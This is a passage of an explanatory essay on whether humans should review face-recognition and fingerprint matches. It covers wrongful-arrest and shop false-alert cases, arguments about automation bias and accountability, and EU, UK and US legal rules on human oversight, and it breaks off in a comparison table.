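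An FBI examiner compared the prints and identified Mayfield. A second examiner verified the identification, and the head of the unit reviewed it and agreed. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A fourth examiner, an independent expert appointed by the court, also said the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police announced that they had matched it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification, and the government later apologised and paid Mayfield $2 million.

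The examiners who wrongly matched Mayfield's fingerprint were specialists comparing minutiae. The Justice Department's Inspector General found in 2006 that the two prints were unusually similar, as expected when a computer selects a print from millions. After the examiners found some points that agreed, they began to see others in the blurred crime-scene print because Mayfield's print had them, which the Inspector General called circular reasoning. The FBI's second examiner also knew what the first had decided.

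Suppose each of four examiners mistakenly accepts one in five close lookalikes. If their errors were independent, all four would accept the same wrong print once in 625 times. If the last three repeated the first one's answer, it would happen once in five. The report would carry four signatures in either case. The fourth examiner in the Mayfield case worked outside the FBI and still agreed, so hiding the first opinion would not remove every shared error. When two prints or faces are very similar, honest reviewers can make the same mistake for the same reason. The Spanish police, who had a better candidate to compare, reached the correct answer.

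Three people reviewed the match in Woodruff's Detroit case, but the process had the same weakness. The second and third reviewers received a lead that a colleague had already chosen, and the court could not establish what either did to test it.

### False alerts in shops

Shop staff usually have less training than police analysts and only moments to decide. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When a camera matched a customer to the watchlist, employees received an alert on their phones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them (including an 11-year-old girl), ordered them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of friends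 and relatives.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had filled the watchlist with poor-quality pictures, had barely trained its staff and did not track how often alerts were wrong. False alerts were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. In one five-day period, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. Employees in any one shop could not see that pattern, but anyone at head office who counted the alerts would have noticed it at once.

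Rite Aid settled the case before any court decided the facts, agreeing to a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot project it had ended before the investigation began.

Staff can also accuse the wrong person when the software has made no mistake. In a London Sainsbury's, three employees approached Warren Rajah, looked back and forth between a phone and his face, and told him to leave. The alert was about another customer. Sainsbury's said its technology had worked and its staff had approached the wrong man, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). If so, the human check caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. Rajah had to send his passport and a photograph to Facewatch, which supplies the system, to prove that he was not on the watchlist.

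SmarterArticles also describes Byron Long, whom staff at a Cardiff shop accused of stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch blamed human error here too. The system seems to have recognised Long correctly, but someone had wrongly recorded him as a thief. Even a careful second comparison of his face with the stored picture could not have revealed this.

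### When review does stop an arrest

The best recent evidence for human review comes from the live camera trial in Western Australia, where police say that officers checked each of the nine incorrect alerts and that none led to an arrest.

Nine false alerts is a small sample. If officers wrongly arrested one in five of the people the system falsely flagged, there would still be about a 13 percent chance of seeing no arrests in nine false alerts. The figures also come from the police themselves. Even so, there is good reason to expect review to work better here than it did in Detroit. An officer who responds to a live alert meets the person before deciding on an arrest, and can ask for a name, look at a document or notice a tattoo. The Detroit investigator saw her mistake as soon as she met Woodruff, but a magistrate had already signed the warrant.

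A false alert can harm an innocent person even without an arrest, because an officer may stop and question them in public. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a British government table, counts incorrect alerts separately from the interventions that follow them. The difference between the two figures is a useful measure of review because it shows how many false alerts officers dismissed without approaching anyone. The first entry covers three days at the Welsh port of Holyhead, where the camera scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts, so officers had nothing to review.

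London's Metropolitan Police reported a single false alert from almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the force has not released the full evaluation. If the figure is right, it suggests that the software rarely raised false alerts at the chosen setting, but one false alert is too few to show how well officers deal with them.

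### Why nobody counts the errors that reviewers catch

A wrongful arrest can leave a warrant, a court file and sometimes a lawsuit. When an analyst rejects a wrong candidate, the person in the photograph usually never hears about it, and the police have little reason to keep a record. The known cases are therefore almost all failures of review, so they cannot show how often review succeeds.

The search that led to Woodruff's arrest is an example. If the woman police were looking for was not in the database, the analyst was right about 72 of the 73 candidates, or nearly 99 percent, but an innocent woman was still jailed. Detroit's former police chief James Craig said that the software used by itself would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. Any system that returns a long list for each search will produce mostly wrong candidates, so his figure, which critics often repeat, is little help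 in judging either the software or the reviewers.

In Britain, CaraComp's figures imply that operators had about 216,000 searches with at least one possible match to review in the year to March 2026. To judge the operators, we would need to know how many possible matches they rejected, how many of those rejections were right, and how many of the matches they accepted were wrong. The police could count the wrongly accepted matches by following each accepted match to the end of the investigation. Correct rejections are harder to count, because a rejected candidate may be the culprit and no one investigates further.

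Because records are missing, it is unclear how serious a problem the fifteen known wrongful arrests in the United States represent. The number would be small if reviewers had stopped thousands of others, but much more worrying if most people arrested in this way never learned that a computer had suggested them. The cases do show that a reviewer's approval can provide very little assurance when nobody has checked where the suspect was at the time of the crime. For Lipps and Richardson, that check came only after months in jail.

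## Should a biometric system ever decide alone?

Human review did not keep Angela Lipps or Jalil Richardson out of jail, and in most experiments the reviewer made a good system less accurate. Possible responses include letting the system decide alone, improving the review, or no longer using the system. The choice depends on what a match is used for as well as on whether people or systems compare faces more accurately, because the same kind of match can open a gate or lead to an arrest.

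### The argument from accuracy

The main argument for automation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system makes fewer errors than the people who review its results.
2. Adding a reviewer creates more errors than it removes.
3. Of two procedures, the one that makes fewer errors is better.
4. So the system should decide without a reviewer.

The first premise is true of good pictures. According to Edakoth and colleagues, current systems can miss fewer than 1 percent of true matches at a threshold that fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers reach. Untrained reviewers are far less accurate. The premise can fail on very poor pictures, but this doesn't justify human review, because people fail on them too. It makes more sense to reject such pictures before any comparison.

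Whether the second premise is true depends on what happens after a reviewer rejects a match. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported matches, 10 of them false, untrained reviewers rejected about 8 of the false matches and 327 of the true ones. Review therefore raised the number of errors from 10 to about 329. Edakoth and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the same experiment that human review is valuable, because even people with no training caught most of the false matches. The count of 329 is also only right if every rejection is final. If a rejection only led to a new picture or a document check, most of the 327 people would lose a few minutes.

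The third premise gives every error the same weight. If some errors do more harm than others, review is worthwhile when:

false matches caught × harm of acting on one > true matches rejected × harm of rejecting one

In the same example, human review would be worthwhile only if acting on a false match were at least about 41 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. If reviewers recognised 95 percent of the true matches, that threshold would fall to about 6 times. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard, only the second group of reviewers would be worth having in a criminal investigation. The comparison is rough, since police who lose one lead may still catch the culprit through other evidence, and the experiment used unusually hard pairs. But it shows that a procedure with more errors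 can still be better, and that whether review is worthwhile can depend on how good the reviewers are.

Even if all three premises were true, they would support automating only the comparison. A perfectly accurate system would still have flagged the shop customer in Cardiff who was wrongly recorded as a thief. A traveller who is the rightful holder of a passport may also be a trafficked child, and a man whom a police camera correctly recognises may no longer be wanted. Accuracy can justify automating the whole action only where knowing who someone is is enough to decide what should happen next.

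### Consistency, audits, speed and privacy

Besides accuracy, automation has the advantage of consistency. A system gives the same two pictures the same score at the end of a shift as at the beginning, whereas individual passport staff in the Australian experiment scored anywhere from 20 to 85 percent. But a consistent system can still be unfair, as the unequal error rates of the British police algorithm showed.

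Automatic decisions are also easier to audit. A tester can run the software on thousands of pictures of known people before anyone uses it, change one thing, and run it again. Nobody can rerun a tired officer's judgement this way. This advantage exists only if the owner keeps the pictures, scores and settings and lets outsiders examine them, and British police would not disclose even their threshold.

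Cary Coglianese, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that many people might prefer an automated system to officials who treat them perfunctorily or take years to decide. He cites eBay, where customers who use the automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. But unlike a dissatisfied eBay customer, someone whom a ration shop refuses usually can't shop elsewhere.

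Automation can also protect people's privacy from human reviewers. A phone compares its owner's face without showing the picture to anyone, and some travellers may prefer a machine to a stranger comparing their face with an old photograph. But the organisation that runs the system may still keep the picture and a record of where the person was, and it can make many more comparisons because automatic ones take so little effort.

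### One fault in millions of decisions

A fault in an automatic system affects everyone who uses it, and it can affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose that an app fails to recognise couriers in 1 percent of its checks. If the failures were independent, a given courier would fail five checks in a row only once in 10 billion times. But the average would also be 1 percent if the software never recognised one courier in a hundred, and that courier could not work. If one officer wrongly rejects a person, the next may accept them, but an algorithm repeats its mistake. If many companies buy the same product, it may reject that person wherever they go.

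Central control also makes faults easier to repair, because an organisation can correct one algorithm much more quickly than it can change the habits of thousands of officials. British police chiefs greatly reduced the bias in face searches by changing the match threshold, then brought the bias back by changing it again. Central control therefore protects people only if those in charge measure the errors and are willing to accept trade-offs to reduce them.

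Some errors, such as those that put an innocent person in jail, do harm that no later correction can undo. A person has to review the case before any action this serious, and the review is useful only if it includes evidence that the system did not have.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq asks whether everyone in Taylor's position has a right to have an official do the same. European law contains a version of this right, but Huq doubts that any general principle justifies it.

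Huq begins by arguing that a right to a human decision must mean that a person judges the individual case after the machine has classified it. People choose a system's design, training data and threshold, so every machine decision already involves some human judgement. A right that required only this would change nothing.

Huq's main objection is that human reviewers often make the results worse. In criminal justice, several studies found that predictions became less accurate when officials overrode a statistical tool. Limiting the right to human review to people the machine has refused would not avoid the problem, because some people it had correctly refused would appeal and win. Wealth and education might also influence who appealed.

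This objection is weaker for a failed fingerprint check than for many other decisions. Officials judging complicated stories about people's income may well believe the wrong people. But a household whose fingerprints the machine cannot read may be able to show a document or use another biometric, such as the iris. This kind of appeal brings in new evidence, so the official does not need to judge fingerprints better than the machine.

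A second defence of the right is that people deserve reasons and a chance to take part. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons. For instance, the US Supreme Court turns down most cases without explaining why. Human thinking is not transparent either, and an official who judges someone in a few minutes may humiliate them more than a machine would. Human decisions often fall short of the ideal, but that does not make the ideal worthless, and someone facing arrest has a much stronger claim to an explanation than someone whose appeal a court has declined to hear.

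Another objection to machine decisions is that they judge people by the statistics of a group. Huq explains it with a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because they would have seen something else if the screen had been another colour. A risk score based on someone's age and neighbourhood is like the owner's guess. A face match is more like the friend's observation, because a picture of somebody else would usually have scored lower. This objection therefore applies less to biometric matching than to crime prediction, although differences in error rates between groups remain a problem.

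Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The machine would have to work well, avoid flawed training data and respect due process, privacy and equality. Courts and regulators would look for faults in the whole system rather than have a person redo each case. Huq also argues that machines should not make decisions that require moral judgement, or decisions for which nobody can measure what matters.

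Critics have answered in different ways:

- Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge a decision, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems.
- Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the idea that flawed human judgement is a good enough reason to bring in machines. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.
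- Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed, both as a way to make decisions accurate and as a protection of dignity, but wants the law to support human agency by other means.

Shany (2023) draws on the history of human rights, in which people have justified new rights by moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. On that account, a right to a human decision could gain recognition even if reviewers did not make decisions more accurate, though recognition would not make them better at comparing faces.

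For biometrics, Huq is right that a reviewer who merely repeats the comparison may add little. But the person affected often knows something that no test of the system could reveal. Lipps knew that she had been in Tennessee. An audit might have reduced false matches the following year, but it could not have cleared her. The right that Kaminski and Urban propose would have served her better than having a reviewer compare her face again, provided that she could have used it before or immediately after the arrest.

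### When review makes a bad system look safe

Requiring human review can also do harm by making people accept a system they would otherwise reject. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people generally cannot do the supervising expected of them. It also finds that the policies still create a false sense of security, so agencies adopt faulty algorithms, and both agencies and suppliers can blame the operator when something goes wrong.

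*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes earlier work by Green and Yiling Chen, outside biometrics, in which participants read the files of people awaiting trial and made decisions about them, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial differences in them. Time pressure makes oversight harder at work. Green pointed out that the people who oversee algorithms have many cases to review and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

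The dispute over the British police threshold fits Green's description well. Without the assurance that trained people checked every match, police and ministers would have had to justify the software's unequal error rates directly. Forces had been using the lower threshold for two years by the time inspectors reported weaknesses in those checks.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight rather than simply removing the reviewers, since a faulty algorithm would still be faulty without them. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and provide evidence that its form of human review works. The public could then examine the case and reject it. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency. It would also delay some useful systems, because good experiments on reviewers take time and few agencies have run any.

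*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how operators can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. No instrument in the control room showed the level directly, so they had worked it out from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

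The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona was similar. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Public attention turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down and later faced possible criminal charges. Operators do not always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the accidents to its software, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish notes that months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard of the accidents.

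An employee who receives a face alert on a phone, with no training and only a few seconds to act, could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The London supermarket whose staff threw out the wrong man may have been right to blame them rather than its technology, but the company was also responsible for what the staff knew about the alerts. Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. In Porcha Woodruff's case, for example, police could have followed up the name Trinidad before seeking a warrant.

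*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a useful condition for holding someone responsible. The system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who cannot see the score, change the threshold or delay the action does not meet this condition. Removing the reviewer would end the unfair blame, but whoever chose the threshold and decided to use the system should still answer for the consequences.

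The findings of Green and Elish, which are sometimes used to argue for full automation, do not support it by themselves. If human review does not work, the system has one safeguard fewer than its owner claimed. Full automation is reasonable only if the system would be acceptable with no reviewer at all. Otherwise, the owner has to find a form of review that passes a test, or do without the system.

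### What if the system made no mistakes?

Some opponents of police face recognition, such as Green, favour banning its use by police regardless of accuracy. This abolitionist position is based on the harm that correct identification can do.

Suppose police search the faces of 10,000 protesters against a database that contains all of them. A system that identifies 80 percent gives police 8,000 names, and one that identifies 99 percent gives them 9,900. The more accurate system takes away the anonymity of 1,900 more people, almost none of whom the police had any reason to look for. People who expect to be identified may stay at home. The search itself causes this harm, whether or not an officer reviews the matches.

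INCLO's *Policing FRT*, a guide from an international network of civil liberties organisations, warns that risks to fundamental rights would multiply even if every police system were "accurate 100 percent of the time". Face recognition could turn people into "walking licence plates" and reveal their politics or religion when they go to a demonstration or a place of worship. People need privacy to exercise other freedoms. Everyone in a police database also becomes a possible suspect in every search, including many people who are there only because they hold a driving licence or passport.

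INCLO accepts that a state may limit these rights for a legitimate purpose if the limit is necessary and proportionate and no less intrusive method would work. Abolitionists go further and deny that police face recognition could ever pass this test, or that the public could rely on police to follow it. Once the cameras and the database exist, a later government could target different people just by changing the watchlist.

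The public safety argument against a ban is that it would also harm people. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, points out that London's Metropolitan Police arrested more than 900 wanted people in one year with the help of live cameras. He says campaigners and academics also once opposed CCTV, which is now widely considered indispensable for solving crimes. He also argues that bans and moratoriums prevent police from collecting the evidence needed for good regulation.

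The arrests are a serious benefit, especially if some of those people would otherwise have hurt someone. But the figure does not show how many of them police would have found anyway, and it cannot include the people who stayed away from a protest. The argument about evidence is only partly convincing. Mansfield measured accuracy with volunteers, and police could do the same without putting the public on a watchlist. However, this would not show how officers behave on an ordinary day.

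Gikay proposes limiting police use of the cameras with rules that would exclude some offences, require independent approval for the deployments that need most scrutiny, and give people a single place to complain. This comes close to the proportionality test that INCLO accepts, so much of the disagreement is about how strictly to apply that test. His reply to someone who wants the cameras banned entirely works only if the crimes prevented matter more than the anonymity lost, and measuring accuracy cannot settle whether they do.

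### A border gate, a refused ration and a street stop

The case for letting a biometric system decide alone is strongest when a border gate accepts a traveller. The main task is to check that the traveller is the person in the passport, and software does this better than most officers. Travellers have to identify themselves at a border anyway, so the gate takes away little anonymity, provided nobody keeps the pictures for other searches. A false match is hard to undo, but an officer who glanced at every accepted traveller would probably miss most convincing impostors too. An officer should decide whether to refuse a traveller, because an officer can examine a document or ask the traveller a question.

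At a ration shop, a machine may reasonably approve a customer alone, but a person should make the final decision on a refusal. Suppose 1,000 households come for food and 30 of them use fake cards. The machine stops all 30, but it also wrongly rejects 2.5 percent of the genuine households, or about 24. Even an official who overrode every refusal would save about 24 families from going without food, while allowing 30 rations to be stolen. Most people would accept that exchange, and an official who checked documents could do better.

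There is also a case for not using the fingerprint check at all. Where false identities are not the main problem, as in Jharkhand, it matters little whether a person or a machine confirms identity. Better evidence could answer this objection, which does not depend on opposing biometrics in general. A state would have a good reason to use the checks if it could show that they cut theft and that every rejected household still got its food.

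A street stop is the weakest case for automation. A match means that a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist. The officer still has to find out whether this is the right person, whether police still want that person and whether a stop is justified. Asking a few questions is often enough, but an automatic instruction to detain would skip these checks. Better review could prevent many wrongful stops, since the officer can get evidence that the camera can't provide. It doesn't answer the objection to scanning crowds, because the system still scans everyone who walks past, even when the officer dismisses a false alert.

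## What does the law require?

In the European Union, police may not detain a passer-by solely because a live camera has matched their face to a watchlist. Few other biometric decisions have such a clear rule. Many laws require a person to take part in the decision but do not specify whether that person must look at anything besides the match.

### What the AI Act requires of a reviewer

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

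- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it.

The Act names automation bias but imposes only a weak duty. The supplier has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but nobody has to show that reviewers resist it. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, students who knew that some labels were wrong still did much worse when a label misled them.

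Organisations that use a high-risk system have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The article sets no test of competence. Years of service may be a poor measure for an employer to use, since long-serving staff at the Australian passport office were no better at comparing faces than newer colleagues.

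A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which includes most police searches of CCTV pictures. Nobody may act on such an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", both competent, trained and authorised. The recital explaining this rule, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and allows one to be the system's operator. It does not expressly require the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer, but two reviewers reduce errors much less if their judgements are not independent.

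The two-person rule also has a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, who are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A country could therefore require two reviewers for a shopping centre's face search but only one for a police search, even though the police can detain the person.

### Which systems need two reviewers?

The two-person rule does not apply to verification. The text in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is the person they claim to be. For identification, the rule applies only if the search is "remote", meaning that the person takes no active part in it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the distinction with examples, including these:

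| Use | Remote identification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | No | It is verification |
| A passport gate compares a traveller with the passport's chip | No | It is verification |
| The same gate also searches a criminal database | Yes | It also identifies |
| A stadium entrance checks fans against a list of banned people | No | Fans step in front of the camera |
| Stadium staff search ceiling-camera pictures after an incident | Yes | Visitors take no part |
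| Police search a photograph taken during custody procedures | No | The suspect takes part |
| Police search a fingerprint found at a crime scene | Yes | The person is absent |

The last two rows match the earlier distinction between searches of fingerprints taken in custody and searches of crime-scene marks, but the guidelines base the distinction on whether the suspect takes part, not on print quality. A suspect can hardly refuse to take part, and the guidelines seem to treat pictures taken by force differently.

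The stadium entrance shows the weakness of this test. Its camera checks every fan against a whole list, as a police camera in the street does. But a fan who is wrongly turned away has no right to a second reviewer, because walking up to the camera counts as taking part. The Commission justifies excluding verification on the grounds that it has only a minor effect on people's rights. That is reasonable for unlocking a phone, but less so for a courier whose income depends on passing a selfie check.

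### When a match is not enough

Article 5 of the Act also bans police from using live remote identification in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Even then, nobody may rely solely on the system's output to make a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person. Article 26 sets the same limit on decisions based on police searches of recorded pictures.

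How much the rule protects people depends on how "solely" is read. If a detective's glance at the two faces were enough to satisfy the rule, the rule would not have helped Angela Lipps, whose match a detective had checked by eye. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* suggest a stricter reading. They treat the rule as an addition to human oversight, and their example of further analysis is checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time, which would have cleared Lipps. But the guidelines are a draft and only say that the analysis "can" include this check, so a court might accept less.

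Police also need approval from a judge or a similar authority to trace a known suspect through recorded images, and they must request it within 48 hours of starting. They do not need approval for the first search to identify an unknown suspect. The kind of search that led police to Porcha Woodruff would therefore need no approval in Europe, although it is the kind most likely to implicate someone unconnected to the crime.

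Police must record each search in the case file and send regulators yearly reports on their use of the system. Article 26 does not mention counting the wrong candidates that reviewers reject or accept, so these reports may not show whether review works.

### Which of these duties apply in December 2026?

Only the rules on live police cameras, in Article 5, are in force, and they have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on human oversight, the two-person rule and the limits on searches of recorded pictures were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the original *Article 113*. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national bodies needed to enforce them were late.

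Systems already in use by December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply if they are intended for public authorities. If only private companies use them, they do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A company that installs face recognition before December 2027 could therefore keep it for years without a second reviewer.

The amendment also weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, a duty that is easier to meet and harder to enforce.

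### Data protection law and automatic decisions

Until the postponed duties start, Europeans have to rely mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

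The conditions are stricter for biometric data used to identify someone. An automatic decision based on such data needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A delivery company could not rely on its contract alone to let an algorithm close a courier's account after a failed selfie check. Unlocking a phone is unlikely to count as a significant decision.

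A separate EU directive governs the police. Its Article 11 forbids solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. If the decision uses biometric data, suitable measures to protect the person must also be in place. The directive already applies to searches of recorded pictures, but the word "solely" causes the same problem here.

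In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule on automated decisions harder to avoid by deciding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. If courts apply this reasoning to biometrics, a match could count as the decision even though an officer formally takes the next step.

### When is a human check only symbolic?

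The clearest answers come from Amsterdam rulings on disputes between drivers and taxi apps. Each depended on whether a person had really taken part in a decision, though none was about face recognition.

A court found that Ola had made automated decisions about workers. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), this gave the workers the right to demand human intervention, state their view and appeal. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that in April 2021 a court treated drivers' dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to reinstate them. Uber had not defended the case, so the court had not tested its account of how it reviewed dismissals.

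WageIndicator's *March 2021* describes another court's ruling on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to Uber, software flagged suspicious behaviour, and two employees of a risk team then had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this as human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim that the decisions were automated.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber had not made clear how qualified its reviewers were or shown that they had spoken to the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

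The court upheld the requests for information from only three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that all the decisions covered by an appeal ruling that month involved meaningful human intervention, and describes staff who contacted drivers and decided after a conversation. This conflicts with the other summaries unless it concerns a different set of decisions. If it does, the rulings are consistent, because a reviewer who talks to the driver can get information that the software did not have.

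The appeal ruling suggests that the AI Act's two-person rule does not guarantee meaningful review. Uber also had two people agree on each decision, and the court still found the review symbolic. Two officers' review of a face match would also be symbolic if they could not explain what they had compared or could not realistically reject the match.

The drivers won a court ruling that entitled them to information about the decisions, but Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

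The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber nearly €825 million. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that helped with the investigation, says that Uber had suspended accounts over suspected fraud and suspended or closed them over low ratings, all without human intervention. Uber denies ever automating permanent closures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*.

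### British law after Bridges

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to automate most decisions with significant effects if they tell the person affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a symbolic check should not count.

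The relaxation excludes automatic decisions based on biometric data used to identify people. These still need explicit consent or a legal basis, much as before. Police follow separate rules, which sometimes let them make an automatic decision without telling the person, for example to protect an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

The rules on automated decisions rarely affect British police searches, because the police say that officers make the decisions. The main ruling on whether review by an officer is enough is the Bridges case of 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff. The force had publicised its cameras and used marked vans, although POST describes the ruling as one about covert use.

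The Court of Appeal found the force's use of the cameras unlawful for three reasons. Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. On bias, the force relied on the fact that an officer checked each match before anyone acted. The court answered that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, and that the force still had a duty to investigate bias despite the check.

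Under Bridges, human review cannot replace testing the software. The judgment did not settle what police must do once they know about bias. Police chiefs knew about bias when they restored the lower threshold for database searches in 2024.

Later cases have been more about surveillance than about mistaken matches. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings British courts must take into account, found that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Moscow police had used face recognition to identify him, correctly, after a peaceful protest on the metro and then to find and arrest him there. In January 2026 the High Court in London heard a challenge by Shaun Thompson, whom police had stopped after a false alert, and the campaigner Silkie Carlo. They argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy still gave officers too much freedom over where to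 use the cameras.

Britain has no act of Parliament specifically on police face recognition, but in November 2026 the government announced plans to introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to monitor them and enforce standards. It also promises measures to make the rules for private companies more consistent with those for the police. These are still plans, so they give no new rights to someone police stop after a false match.

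### American states and the Detroit settlement

No U.S. federal law requires a person to check a face match or specifically forbids police from arresting someone based on one. At the end of 2024, about fifteen states had some law on police use of face recognition. In the other states, what officers must do depends mostly on their department's policy and the general requirement of probable cause.

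A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when a state or local agency uses face recognition to make a decision with serious effects. Such decisions include those about criminal justice, housing, employment, and access to food and water, so the law would apply to a refusal like those at India's ration shops. The reviewer must be trained in what the system can and cannot do and how to interpret its output, and must have the authority to change the decision. Colorado adopted similar rules in 2022.

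A trained reviewer with full authority can still mistake one stranger for another. Washington and Colorado therefore also forbid police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause. Maryland's 2024 law goes further and requires additional evidence that police obtained independently.

Police might get around such rules by presenting a witness's choice from a line-up as additional evidence, as they could have done in Woodruff's case. Detroit's 2024 settlement prevents this by barring warrants based only on a match and a line-up. It also requires training on the risks of face recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and a review of cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

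Detroit has the most precise rule against the mistake that led to Woodruff's arrest, but the rule covers only that city's police. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 2028. After that, the city could relax the policy unless a new law or agreement prevents it.

Private companies have even fewer duties to check their matches. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting a face scan and lets people sue companies that don't, but it does not require anyone to review a match. The FTC acted against Rite Aid under its general power to stop unfair business practices. In most states, store staff who trust an alert break no specific rule.

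### How the rules compare

Australia has one of the shortest rules. It requires federal agencies to "maintain manual control over biometric decision making" so that human operators can override and correct errors. An agency could apparently let a system act first and have staff correct it later. The rule does not specify who these operators are, what they must know or how someone can request a correction.

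| Rule | Uses covered | Who must review | Competence required | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's two-person rule, from December 2027 | Remote identification, with possible exceptions for police and borders | Two people, separately | Competence, training and authority | Ask for an explanation of some decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | A person, usually on request | Authority and competence to change the decision | Contest the decision, complain or claim compensation |
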